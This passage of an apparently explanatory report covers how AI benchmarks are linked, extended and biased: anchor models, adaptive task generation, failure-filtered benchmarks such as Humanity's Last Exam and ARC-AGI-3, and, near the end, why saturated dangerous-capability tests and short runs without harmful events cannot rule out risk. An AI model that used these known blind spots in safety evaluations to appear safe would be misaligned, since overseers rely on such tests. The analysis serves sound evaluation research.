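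## How do new tasks make a hidden trend visible again?

Researchers can make hidden growth visible again by adding tasks that the newest models sometimes fail. Suppose someone adds 200 tasks of difficulty 4 to the benchmark in the eight-model example. The eighth model's expected score then differs widely between the three scenarios that the old tasks could not separate:

| Eighth model's ability | Old tasks (difficulty 0) | New tasks (difficulty 4) |
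|---|---|---|
| +4 (growth stopped) | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| +5 (steady growth) | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| +7 (leap) | 99.9% | 95.3% |

The scores for a halt and for steady growth are 23 points apart on the new tasks, almost five times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.1 points, or about one standard error, on the old tasks. For a model of ability 5, each new task provides about 30 times as much information as an old one, so it would take about 5,900 old tasks to match the 200 new ones.

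### Why an older model has to take the new tasks

The table assumes we know that the new tasks have difficulty 4, but nobody knows how hard a new task is for AI until AI systems have tried it. A score of 73.1% shows only that the model's ability is one logit above the tasks' difficulty. The model could have ability 5 and the tasks difficulty 4, which would mean growth continued, or the model could have ability 4 and the tasks difficulty 3, which would mean it stopped. Testing the eighth model on more tasks of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same score.

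An older model can settle the question. The fifth model scored 88.1% on the old tasks, so we know that its ability is about 2:

| | If the new tasks have difficulty 4 | If they have difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth model's ability | 5 | 4 |
| Eighth model's score on the new tasks | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Fifth model's score on the new tasks | 11.9% | 26.9% |

The two predictions for the fifth model are 15 points apart, and its score has a standard error of only two to three points. The fifth model is an anchor, a system or task that appears in both the old and new tests and so puts them on one scale.

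Some models make better anchors than others. An anchor has to score well away from 0% and 100% on both sets of tasks, since one score gives its ability and the other gives the difficulty of the new tasks. With 200 tasks in each set, the possible anchors compare as follows:

| Anchor | Score on the old tasks | Score on the new tasks | Standard error of the new tasks' difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
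| Model 3 | 50.0% | 1.8% | 0.55 logits |
| Model 4 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 0.37 logits |
| Model 5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.31 logits |
| Model 6 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 0.37 logits |
| Model 7 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 0.55 logits |

The best anchor is the model halfway between the two sets. With model 5 as the anchor, the standard error of the eighth model's ability is 0.35 logits, compared with 0.87 from the old tasks alone.

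*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests where a language model compares each system's answers with those of one fixed anchor model. Very strong and very weak models made the worst anchors. For example, OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 questions, so those questions could not show which of the others was better.

Old tasks can also be anchors, but only while new models still fail some of them. The eighth model fails about one in 150, so keeping 50 old tasks in the new test would reveal almost nothing about its ability.

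Running the seventh and eighth models on the new tasks is enough if we only want to measure the gap in ability between them. Their log-odds differ by that gap, however difficult the tasks are. The standard error of the gap is 0.21 logits, small enough to distinguish a one-logit step from no step.

### How many anchors does a link need?

The example assumes that one logit represents the same difference in ability on both sets of tasks. As with joined benchmarks, a difference in slope would make growth look faster or slower than it is. Measuring that difference in slope requires several anchors of different ability.

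*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined how well results on old and new tasks can be linked, using seven AI systems with time horizons on both the old and current versions of METR's task suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the current one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). The same progress therefore looks about 20% faster on the current suite, which roughly matches the shorter doubling time METR found after switching suites.

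Seven anchors are too few to measure such a stretch well. Costa calculates that a link with six or seven systems has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if the stretch is about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% stretch would take 23 to 31 systems if they were spread over the scale like the existing ones. Choosing anchors from the whole range of scores could reduce that number considerably.

The choice of scale also matters. Costa also compared six models on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In logits, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98, so the new test looked harder by a constant amount. In percentages, the slope was 1.31, which would suggest that the new test exaggerates differences between models. The two tests also differ in content and in the number of answer options, so neither slope proves that they measure the same ability.

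### Keeping the conditions the same

An anchor, a system run on both tests, links them only if the conditions are the same for each. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the anchors under both the old and the new configuration, on the same tasks where possible. It adds that linking the scores of complete agents (a model plus its harness) doesn't support claims about the models alone.

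METR faced this problem in January 2026, when it changed its tasks and also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, solved significantly more tasks in Vivaria.

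METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both programs and got nearly identical horizons. It concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change in its estimates. These reruns were necessary to tell whether a new horizon differed because of the tasks or the software.

If a language model grades the answers, the grader has to stay the same too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading a grader to a newer version from the same family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. One version became unavailable to the researchers during the study. Having the grader rescore the same 20 essays was enough to catch four of five such shifts.

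### Writing the next tasks early

New tasks are most useful if they exist before the current ones saturate. In the example, tasks of difficulty 4 carry at least half their maximum information about abilities between 2.2 and 5.8. If someone writes them when the eighth model appears, the leading model, improving by two logits a year, leaves that range within five months. If they had been ready when the sixth model appeared, they would have stayed informative for almost a year and a half. The best anchors, models 5 and 6, would also have been recent enough to run easily.

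Waiting to add new tasks also makes the existing estimates less reliable. METR notes that its results became more sensitive to the choice of analysis as its suite saturated, which is why one model's estimated horizon could range from five hours to more than 14 hours.

But new tasks can also be too hard. If they had difficulty 10, the eighth model would solve fewer than 1% of them and the older models almost none. The tasks could not measure the ability of any of these models, and there would be no anchor to link them to the old tasks. A series of overlapping task sets avoids both problems, as long as models that the previous set still measures well can solve some of the tasks in each new set.

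### Adaptive testing, step by step

Adaptive testing chooses the next tasks based on the results so far. Some university admissions tests, for example, give candidates harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to existing AI benchmarks. The program starts with an average ability estimate and asks a question of about that difficulty. After each answer, it updates the estimate, calculates how informative each unused question would be at that level, and picks one of the top five at random. It asks at least 30 questions, then stops once the standard error is small enough or it reaches 500. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, 41 questions gave nearly the same ability estimates as all 5,600.

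This saves a lot of time, but it can't extend a scale. If all the available tasks have difficulty 0, even the most informative one is almost useless for measuring a model of ability 5.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, therefore added a way to generate missing tasks. Each of their tasks is a software project with planted security flaws, which an AI agent has to find and repair without breaking the program. The procedure has five steps:

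1. **Estimate ability.** They ran six models, each in two harnesses, on 150 starting tasks. An IRT model then estimated the ability of each combination and the difficulty and slope of each task.
2. **Find where information is lacking.** For each level of ability, they divided the share of agents near that level by the information that the existing tasks carry there. This ratio, the information gap, is largest where many agents are and few tasks can tell them apart.
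3. **Select or generate tasks.** They looked for existing tasks of about the right difficulty. If there were none, a group of AI agents wrote new ones, with settings for the size of the project, the number of flaws and the depth of testing.
4. **Validate the tasks.** The program accepted a task only if the reference solution got full marks, the flawed version still worked as software but failed the security tests, and the tests caught a set of deliberately weakened solutions. It sent failed tasks back for repair up to ten times, then discarded them.
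5. **Re-estimate and repeat.** The agents attempted the accepted tasks, and the IRT model was fitted again. The later rounds added 80, 50, 40 and 33 tasks, for a total of 353.

The validation can't guarantee that the scoring is right. When security experts reviewed 100 repairs that had passed the tests, they judged eight incomplete.

Re-estimating difficulty matters because the generator controls it only roughly. Luo and colleagues made easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of the easy versions, 27% of the medium and 13% of the hard, so the settings worked on average. But the results followed the intended order for only 73% of the tasks. Someone who relied on a single task's intended difficulty without testing it on models would often be wrong.

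### How much does the adaptive choice save?

Luo and colleagues compared their method with two others that started from the same 150 tasks but did not use the agents' results to decide what to generate. They counted how many accepted tasks each method needed to shrink the largest information gap to 30% of its initial size:

| Method | Accepted tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Adaptive generation | 244 |
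| Random generation | 328 |
| One-shot generation | 346 |

The adaptive method needed 26% fewer tasks than random generation and 29% fewer than one-shot generation. The difference is proportionally larger excluding the 150 shared tasks, with 94 new tasks for the adaptive method, 178 for random generation and 196 for one-shot generation. However, the comparison favours the adaptive method, because the information gap is what that method is designed to reduce.

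A check is more convincing when it uses models that played no part in building the test. Luo and colleagues set aside three of their nine models, held the 353 tasks and their estimated difficulties constant, and tested how quickly each way of choosing tasks approached the ability estimate from the full set. Adaptive selection reached the target error of 0.15 units after 140 tasks, random selection after 181 and a fixed order after 194.

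This check covers only selecting tasks from the finished collection, not generating new ones for models that are too strong for it. All nine models were in use in 2026, and none solved more than 28.3% of the tasks. The savings may not carry over to a much stronger model, which could find most of the 353 tasks too easy.

Generating the tasks cost about $0.64 each, or about $226 for the whole test. Luo and colleagues estimate that running nine models in two harnesses on all the tasks cost roughly $5,000, or a little under $300 for each combination of model and harness. Rerunning one old model in one harness therefore costs slightly more than generating the whole test. METR's tasks are far more expensive because people have to be paid to complete them.

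### Why adaptive percentages are not comparable

An adaptive test gives each model tasks near its own ability, so every model solves about half. In the eight-model example, the third model would take tasks of difficulty 0 and the eighth tasks of difficulty 5. Both would score 50%, so a chart of these percentages would be flat by design, even though the eighth model is five logits more able.

The result of an adaptive test is therefore the ability estimate, which accounts for task difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that, unlike a raw pass rate, such an estimate stays on a common scale when different models answer different questions.

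Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, tried to predict each system's score on the whole of Terminal-Bench 2.0 from only 20 tasks. The raw percentage was off by an average of 7.3 points with randomly chosen tasks and 13.2 points with adaptively chosen ones. An IRT estimate from the same adaptively chosen tasks was off by only 3.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the raw percentage was no worse with adaptive tasks than with random ones, but the IRT estimate was still about twice as accurate.

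An accurate ability estimate depends on accurate task difficulties. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) set task difficulties using a panel of nine reference models. Removing any one of the nine hardly changed the results, moving the removed model's ability estimate by at most 0.08 logits. When a new model was more able than every model on the panel, their program generated tasks that the new model solved about half the time, then ran the panel on those tasks to measure their difficulty.

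The extra tasks noticeably changed the ability estimates. On the original tasks, the small open model Falcon-H1R-7B had an estimated ability of 1.38 at following detailed instructions, compared with 0.96 for the best panel model. Adding 49 tasks near Falcon-H1R-7B's level raised its estimate to 1.76. The reported standard error was only 0.03 because it leaves out any error in the task difficulties. For a model beyond all the anchors, those errors can matter much more than random variation in the model's answers.

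### How harder tests separated GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Sceptics objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why the models' scores were similar.

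Many benchmarks in the early comparisons were close to saturated. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the ceiling on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on CyberGym, where models must crash programs using known vulnerabilities. The gap became visible on two harder benchmarks released later. ExploitBench has 41 vulnerabilities in the V8 JavaScript engine, and models earn credit for each of 16 steps toward full control. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, and a model succeeds only if it can run code of its choice.

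The other reason, unrelated to saturation, was that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Harder tasks would not have corrected that confusion, because the evaluators had measured a different model.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the ECI method. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The new benchmarks made these leads visible, but their size is still quite uncertain.

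The harder benchmarks also needed corrections. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack it asks for, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, though any ceiling of at least 50% gave similar results. Part of the measured jump also came from a set of smart contracts that Mythos Preview exploited without failure. That perfect score gives only a lower limit on the model's ability, so a harder test might have shown a larger lead.

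No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding vulnerabilities, as opposed to exploiting them. Epoch AI instead used public records from 21 organisations, in which the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI could therefore confirm a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities but not in finding them.

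### What new tasks cannot recover

New tasks can measure only the models that someone can still run. Suppose that in the eight-model example the developer had withdrawn models 6 and 7 before anyone wrote the tasks of difficulty 4. We could still use model 5 as the anchor and estimate model 8's ability at about 5, which gives average growth of two logits a year since model 5. But the only evidence about model 7 would be its old score of 98.2%. The estimated step from model 7 to model 8 would be one logit, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 2.2. Growth could therefore have stopped or doubled at the last step, and we couldn't find out which by writing more tests.

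This has already happened to part of METR's series. When METR introduced the current suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. Others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them.

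Saved transcripts help a little, since researchers can grade old answers in new ways, but they can't show how an old model would have done on a task it was never given. Even a model that is still available may score zero on tasks written for newer models. Rerunning it in a modern harness measures what it can do with today's tools, which may be more than anyone could make it do when it was released.

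Models with published weights are the safest anchors, because no developer can withdraw the copies that researchers already have. Costa recommends running the same set of them on every new version of a test. However, METR had published time horizons for 26 of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample, and none of the 26 was an open-weight model.

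## What bias enters when tasks are chosen because current models fail them?

The simplest way to find tasks that the newest models fail is to run those models on a pool of candidate tasks and keep the ones they fail. But then the choice of tasks depends on the ability the tasks are meant to measure. A model may fail a task because the task is too hard or because that attempt went badly, and this method keeps both kinds of task.

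Suppose a model attempts 1,000 candidate tasks once each. It has an 80% chance of solving each task in one half and a 20% chance in the other:

| Tasks | Number | Expected failures, which the evaluator keeps | Expected successes if the model retries those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| Harder half | 500 | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 160 |

The model's recorded score on the 500 kept tasks is zero, because the evaluator kept only its failures. When the same model tries them again, it scores 32%. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks like a large advance on a chart.

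A better model gets the same boost from the filter. A successor one logit more able would score about 51% on the kept tasks, but only 19 of those points would come from its greater ability. The other 32 would come from the filter.

The filter also distorts comparisons between equally able models. Suppose a second model also finds half of the candidate tasks easy and half hard, but its strengths are unrelated to those of the model used as the filter. It would score 50% on the kept tasks, 18 points more than the first model. Real models share many strengths, so the advantage would usually be smaller.

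### Four ways to reduce the bias

The easiest remedy is to discard the filtering run and test the model again on the tasks that passed the filter. In the example, this gives the correct baseline of 32%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The fresh run is still necessary when the filter requires several failures. If the filter required three failures in a row, about 260 tasks would remain, and the model would still solve 21% of them on the next attempt.

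Evaluators can also filter with several models, so that the filter doesn't lower only one model's score. If both models in the example have to fail a task, each scores 32% on the remaining tasks, and they tie again. A third model with unrelated strengths that wasn't used in the filter would still score 50%. For this reason, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Dynabench* filtering with models of many different designs, but they acknowledge that nobody can include models that don't exist yet. Their platform lets people write examples that a current language model gets wrong and other people get right.

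A third safeguard is to keep a random sample of the candidate tasks, regardless of whether the model solves them. The model in the example would score about 50% on this sample and 32% on the filtered tasks, and the difference shows how much harder the filter made the test. Kiela and colleagues similarly suggest combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones and testing new models on all earlier rounds.

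Finally, evaluators can fix the selection rules before they see any results, including how many times an author may submit a task. A task that a model solves 80% of the time has a 49% chance of passing the filter if its author can submit it three times. If authors may keep rewording their tasks until the model fails, many easy tasks will get through.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions that nearly 1,000 experts helped to write. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer passed if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 passing questions, which human experts then reviewed.

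In roughly four out of five attempts, the models did well enough that the question was rejected. Some attempts may have been new versions of the same question, so this isn't an exact success rate. GPT-4o and o1, which were both used to filter the questions, scored 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished benchmark. Because these scores cover only questions that passed the filter, they are little evidence of how the models would do on the questions that experts first thought of.

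Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers to randomness in the models' output, the same effect as in the example, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Guessing can also raise scores, since about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and blind guessing on those alone would earn up to 4.8% overall. Four of the eight models tested at launch scored less than that.

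The highest score at launch was 13.4%, from o3-mini, which had not been used to filter the questions and was tested only on the text ones. Some of its lead over the models used as filters may therefore come from how the questions were selected.

### Why short-lived benchmarks are weak evidence of fast progress

Phan and colleagues thought models might plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, since earlier benchmarks had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. But a benchmark's lifespan depends on how far its authors aim above current models as well as on how fast models improve. Suppose ability grows by two logits a year, as in the eight-model example, and all the tasks in a benchmark are equally hard:

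| Difficulty above the leading model | Leading model's score at release | Years until the best score reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 1.1 |
| 2 logits | 11.9% | 2.1 |
| 4 logits | 1.8% | 3.1 |
| 6 logits | 0.2% | 4.1 |

Ability grows at the same rate in every row. If benchmark authors set task difficulty a little closer to the leading models' ability each year, each new benchmark would saturate sooner than the last, even if ability grew at a constant rate. To infer a rate of growth from a benchmark's lifespan, we need to know how hard its tasks were relative to the models, on a scale shared with other tests.

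Low starting scores are just as easy to misread. If a draft benchmark is easy for current models, its author will probably make it harder before publishing it. New benchmarks would then start near zero whether progress was slow or fast.

### ARC-AGI-3 from 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people who tried it could finish it. The foundation selected for AI failure when it chose the kind of task, since it designs every version of its benchmark to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It doesn't describe removing individual games that a particular model had solved.

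The best score rose quickly after the launch in March 2026:

| Model | Official test or Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra's two September 2026 scores are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

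These percentages depend on how efficiently a model completes levels, so they are not shares of games won. For each level the model completes, the evaluators divide the number of actions a capable human needed by the number the model needed, then square the result. A model that finishes every level with four times as many actions as the human scores 6%. A successor that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs the same number scores 100%. Each successor halves the number of actions, but the first gains 19 points and the second gains 75. Steady improvement in efficiency would therefore look like a sudden acceleration.

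The scoring rule has also changed. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses a different human baseline and puts Opus 4.6 ahead, with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. Scores from an earlier preview of the benchmark are even less comparable. The preview had only six games and ranked systems by the number of levels completed, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Its winner, a small program that searched for useful actions, scored 12.58% in summer 2025. Plotting that score alongside the later ones would make AI appear to get much worse between 2025 and March 2026.

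The harness also has a large effect on scores. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many news reports, including The Next Web's, still compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

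The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two similar settings. That is nearly five times its official score, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions only a tripling, so the two scores may not cover the same games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and the developer reports them, but he concedes that scores from different providers may then not be fully comparable.

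Developers may also have trained for this kind of game. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests that general puzzle-solving improved less than the ARC-AGI-3 scores imply, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on similar games.

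### What the rises still establish

The rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is evidence of progress. Both scores come from the Standard harness, and neither model existed when the foundation chose the games, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. AI systems can now play unfamiliar games of this kind efficiently, which they could not do in March.

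FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, supports a similar conclusion. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3% by December, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for September 2026. Between those two results, in June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

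The corrections can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 31.3% would mean it solved 54% of the others, still far below 98%. The later model is clearly much better at such problems.

But neither benchmark shows whether progress in general ability sped up. Even if ability grows steadily, scores rise steeply once they leave the floor, and training aimed at one kind of task could make the rise steeper. Both benchmarks are also nearly saturated now, ARC-AGI-3 at least in the adapter.

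### A theory of repeated selection

Dynabench repeats the selection many times. People find a model's mistakes, developers use them to train a better model, and people then look for mistakes in that one. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models keep improving under this process. In their basic model, the goal is to classify the examples in a fixed population correctly, and each round has three steps:

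1. Developers train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current data.
2. Annotators find the examples in the population that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these errors with the original data and all the errors from earlier rounds, to form the data for the next round.

The classifiers from all the rounds then vote on each example, and the majority decides. If ε is zero, no classifier repeats a mistake already in its data, so no two classifiers are wrong about the same example, and three rounds are enough for a perfect result.

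If ε is above zero, three rounds can reduce the error to the order of ε², as long as the original data resemble the population. The first classifier misclassifies at most a share ε of the population. The cases it gets wrong make up half of the data in the second round, so the second classifier can misclassify at most a share 2ε of those cases. Both are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of the population. The same reasoning gives limits of 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs, so the majority vote is wrong on at most their sum, 11ε². When ε is 1%, this limit is 0.11%.

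Further rounds may not help. As the collection grows, each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of it, so a new classifier can repeat old mistakes with little effect on its overall error rate. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain at or above ε²/8 however many rounds there are. This is a worst case, but in their simulations on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs, the average error also stopped falling before it reached zero, even though perfect classification was possible.

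They also studied a nested design, which runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. It reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds of annotation instead of three.

Choosing questions that a model fails also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys and a model solves 90% of the others. It will fail about 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 34% of the questions it fails will be faulty. Shirali and colleagues prove a related result, that randomly labelled examples can become a substantial part of the collected data if their share is larger than ε.

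The theory optimistically assumes that annotators can find all of a classifier's mistakes, that developers always reach the error rate ε, and that there is no sampling error. These assumptions make the negative results more convincing, because progress can stall even under these conditions, but they make the positive results less useful as practical advice.

The theory also assumes that developers train on the mistakes, whereas evaluators use benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam mainly for testing. The stall therefore doesn't imply that progress in language models will stop. The more relevant lesson is that scores on newly collected failures can't show progress, because each new classifier fails, by definition, all the examples that annotators have just collected against it. A chart of those scores would stay at zero even while the classifiers improved, so Shirali and colleagues define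 progress by the error on the fixed population.

### Choosing the subject

Selection can also change what a series of benchmarks measures. The first two versions of ARC-AGI test whether a system can infer a rule from a few examples, while the third tests whether it can explore a game and find the goal. Opus 5 scored 97.5%, 90.4% and 30.2% on the three versions. The last score is lower partly because the foundation looked for something AI systems were still bad at, so treating the three versions as increasingly difficult tests of one ability would be a mistake. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and humans that the series measures "definitionally a moving target".

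Regression to the mean can affect whole subjects as well as single tasks. A model may be especially weak in one subject because its developer happened to use little relevant training data. If evaluators choose that subject for their next benchmark, later models will probably do better on it even if their average ability across all subjects hasn't changed.

Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions so that software can grade the answers, and Dynabench began with tasks where it is easy to tell whether a model is wrong. Such tasks are often easy to train on, because developers can automatically reward correct answers. Benchmarks made up of them may therefore overestimate progress in work that is harder to check. Phan and colleagues caution that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself show that a model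 can do research on its own.

Whoever selects the tasks can also influence which developer looks best. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that a benchmark's producer can do this without changing any scores, by choosing which abilities to include and when to retire tasks. Setting each subject's share in advance, without looking at model results, would reduce this risk and make successive versions of a benchmark easier to compare.

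### When authors can no longer check the answers

All these remedies assume that someone can still write tasks that the best models fail. Marro and colleagues describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which this becomes impractical. The cause could be that people can no longer reliably write hard enough questions, verify the reference answers, assess whole solutions, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Any one of these problems would undermine ordinary benchmarks.

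One proposed alternative is for AI models to write the questions and criticise each other's answers. An answer counts as correct unless a critic points out a specific error and a judge confirms it. A panel of other models judges first, and humans decide if its members disagree. Checking whether one step of a 50-page proof is wrong can be much easier than confirming the whole proof. In a maths test with eight language models, the scores were stable and correlated with other measures of capability.

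This method can rank models, but it would be harder to use to estimate a trend. An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, and stronger critics may find errors that earlier ones missed. The standard for a correct answer can therefore rise over time and hide some of the improvement. The model that writes a question must also give an answer that survives criticism from all the other models, which limits how far the questions can exceed current models' abilities.

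Esposito and Zhang also expect cost to become a problem. They assume that each further increase in difficulty costs more than the last, because few experts can write tasks at the frontier. For example, if a question costs $500 today and the price doubles with every logit of difficulty, keeping up with growth of two logits a year would raise the price to $32,000 within three years.

Their evidence supports scarcity more strongly than such a steep rise. They use data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, which supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The pay premium over a worker's main job was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult work pays more, but the data don't directly measure the cost of writing tasks that leading models fail.

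Evaluators can write some hard tasks that they couldn't solve themselves. A program can measure how much faster a piece of code runs even if nobody knows how to speed it up further, and a computer can check a formal proof that no human could have found. Evaluators could keep writing hard tasks of this kind for longer than tasks they must be able to solve. But if they increasingly rely on such tasks, their benchmarks will mainly measure progress in work that machines can check.

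## What do flat results on risk tests show?

Developers and governments also use tests to decide whether an AI model is dangerous. Some measure capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and others measure how often a model does something harmful. Developers usually want evidence from these tests that the model can't or won't do something. When a model scores near 100% on a capability test, the test can no longer provide that evidence. A run of zeros on a behaviour test may only mean that the test was too small to catch rare harmful behaviour, and a comparison that finds no difference may be too imprecise to detect one.

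### When a dangerous-capability test saturates

Many capability tests cover skills that a model would need to be dangerous, so failing rules the danger out, but a model that passes may still be harmless. Suppose that dangerous models always pass such a test. If half of the harmless models also pass, a pass doubles the odds that a model is dangerous. Once 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises those odds by only about 5%. A failure would still be reassuring, but the leading models no longer fail these tests.

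Claude Mythos Preview reached this point on several tests at once. Anthropic ran it ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, and it solved every challenge each time. If the 350 attempts are treated as independent, its success rate on these challenges is above 99.1% with 95% confidence. For new challenges of the same kind, the effective sample size is closer to 35, which lowers the limit to about 92%. Neither figure measures success on harder attacks. The model also saturated nearly all of the company's other tests modeled on hacking competitions, and Anthropic is considering whether to keep reporting them.

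Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills can no longer show that a model is below the company's threshold. Anthropic has stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum score because they don't separate recent models. In one task without a maximum, models had to speed up the training of a language model. The average speed-up was 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos, all far above the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work. This score still shows progress, but nobody knows which speed-up would indicate a dangerous level of research ability.

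Without a usable test, Anthropic relied on evidence that it calls noisy or subjective, including the bend in its capability index and reports from staff. In a survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. Anthropic was less confident than before in placing a model below the threshold, partly because the tests were saturated, but saturation doesn't show that Mythos was dangerous.

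Developers can test on both sides of a danger threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends including some tasks below the dangerous level, so that evaluators can watch a model approach it. It also recommends that developers agree on what would count as crossing the threshold before they see the results.

### No harmful events in n trials

At the other end of the scale, a model may go through a whole test without doing anything harmful. If the true rate of harmful events is p and the n trials are independent, the probability of seeing none is

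(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so n·p ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful events per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
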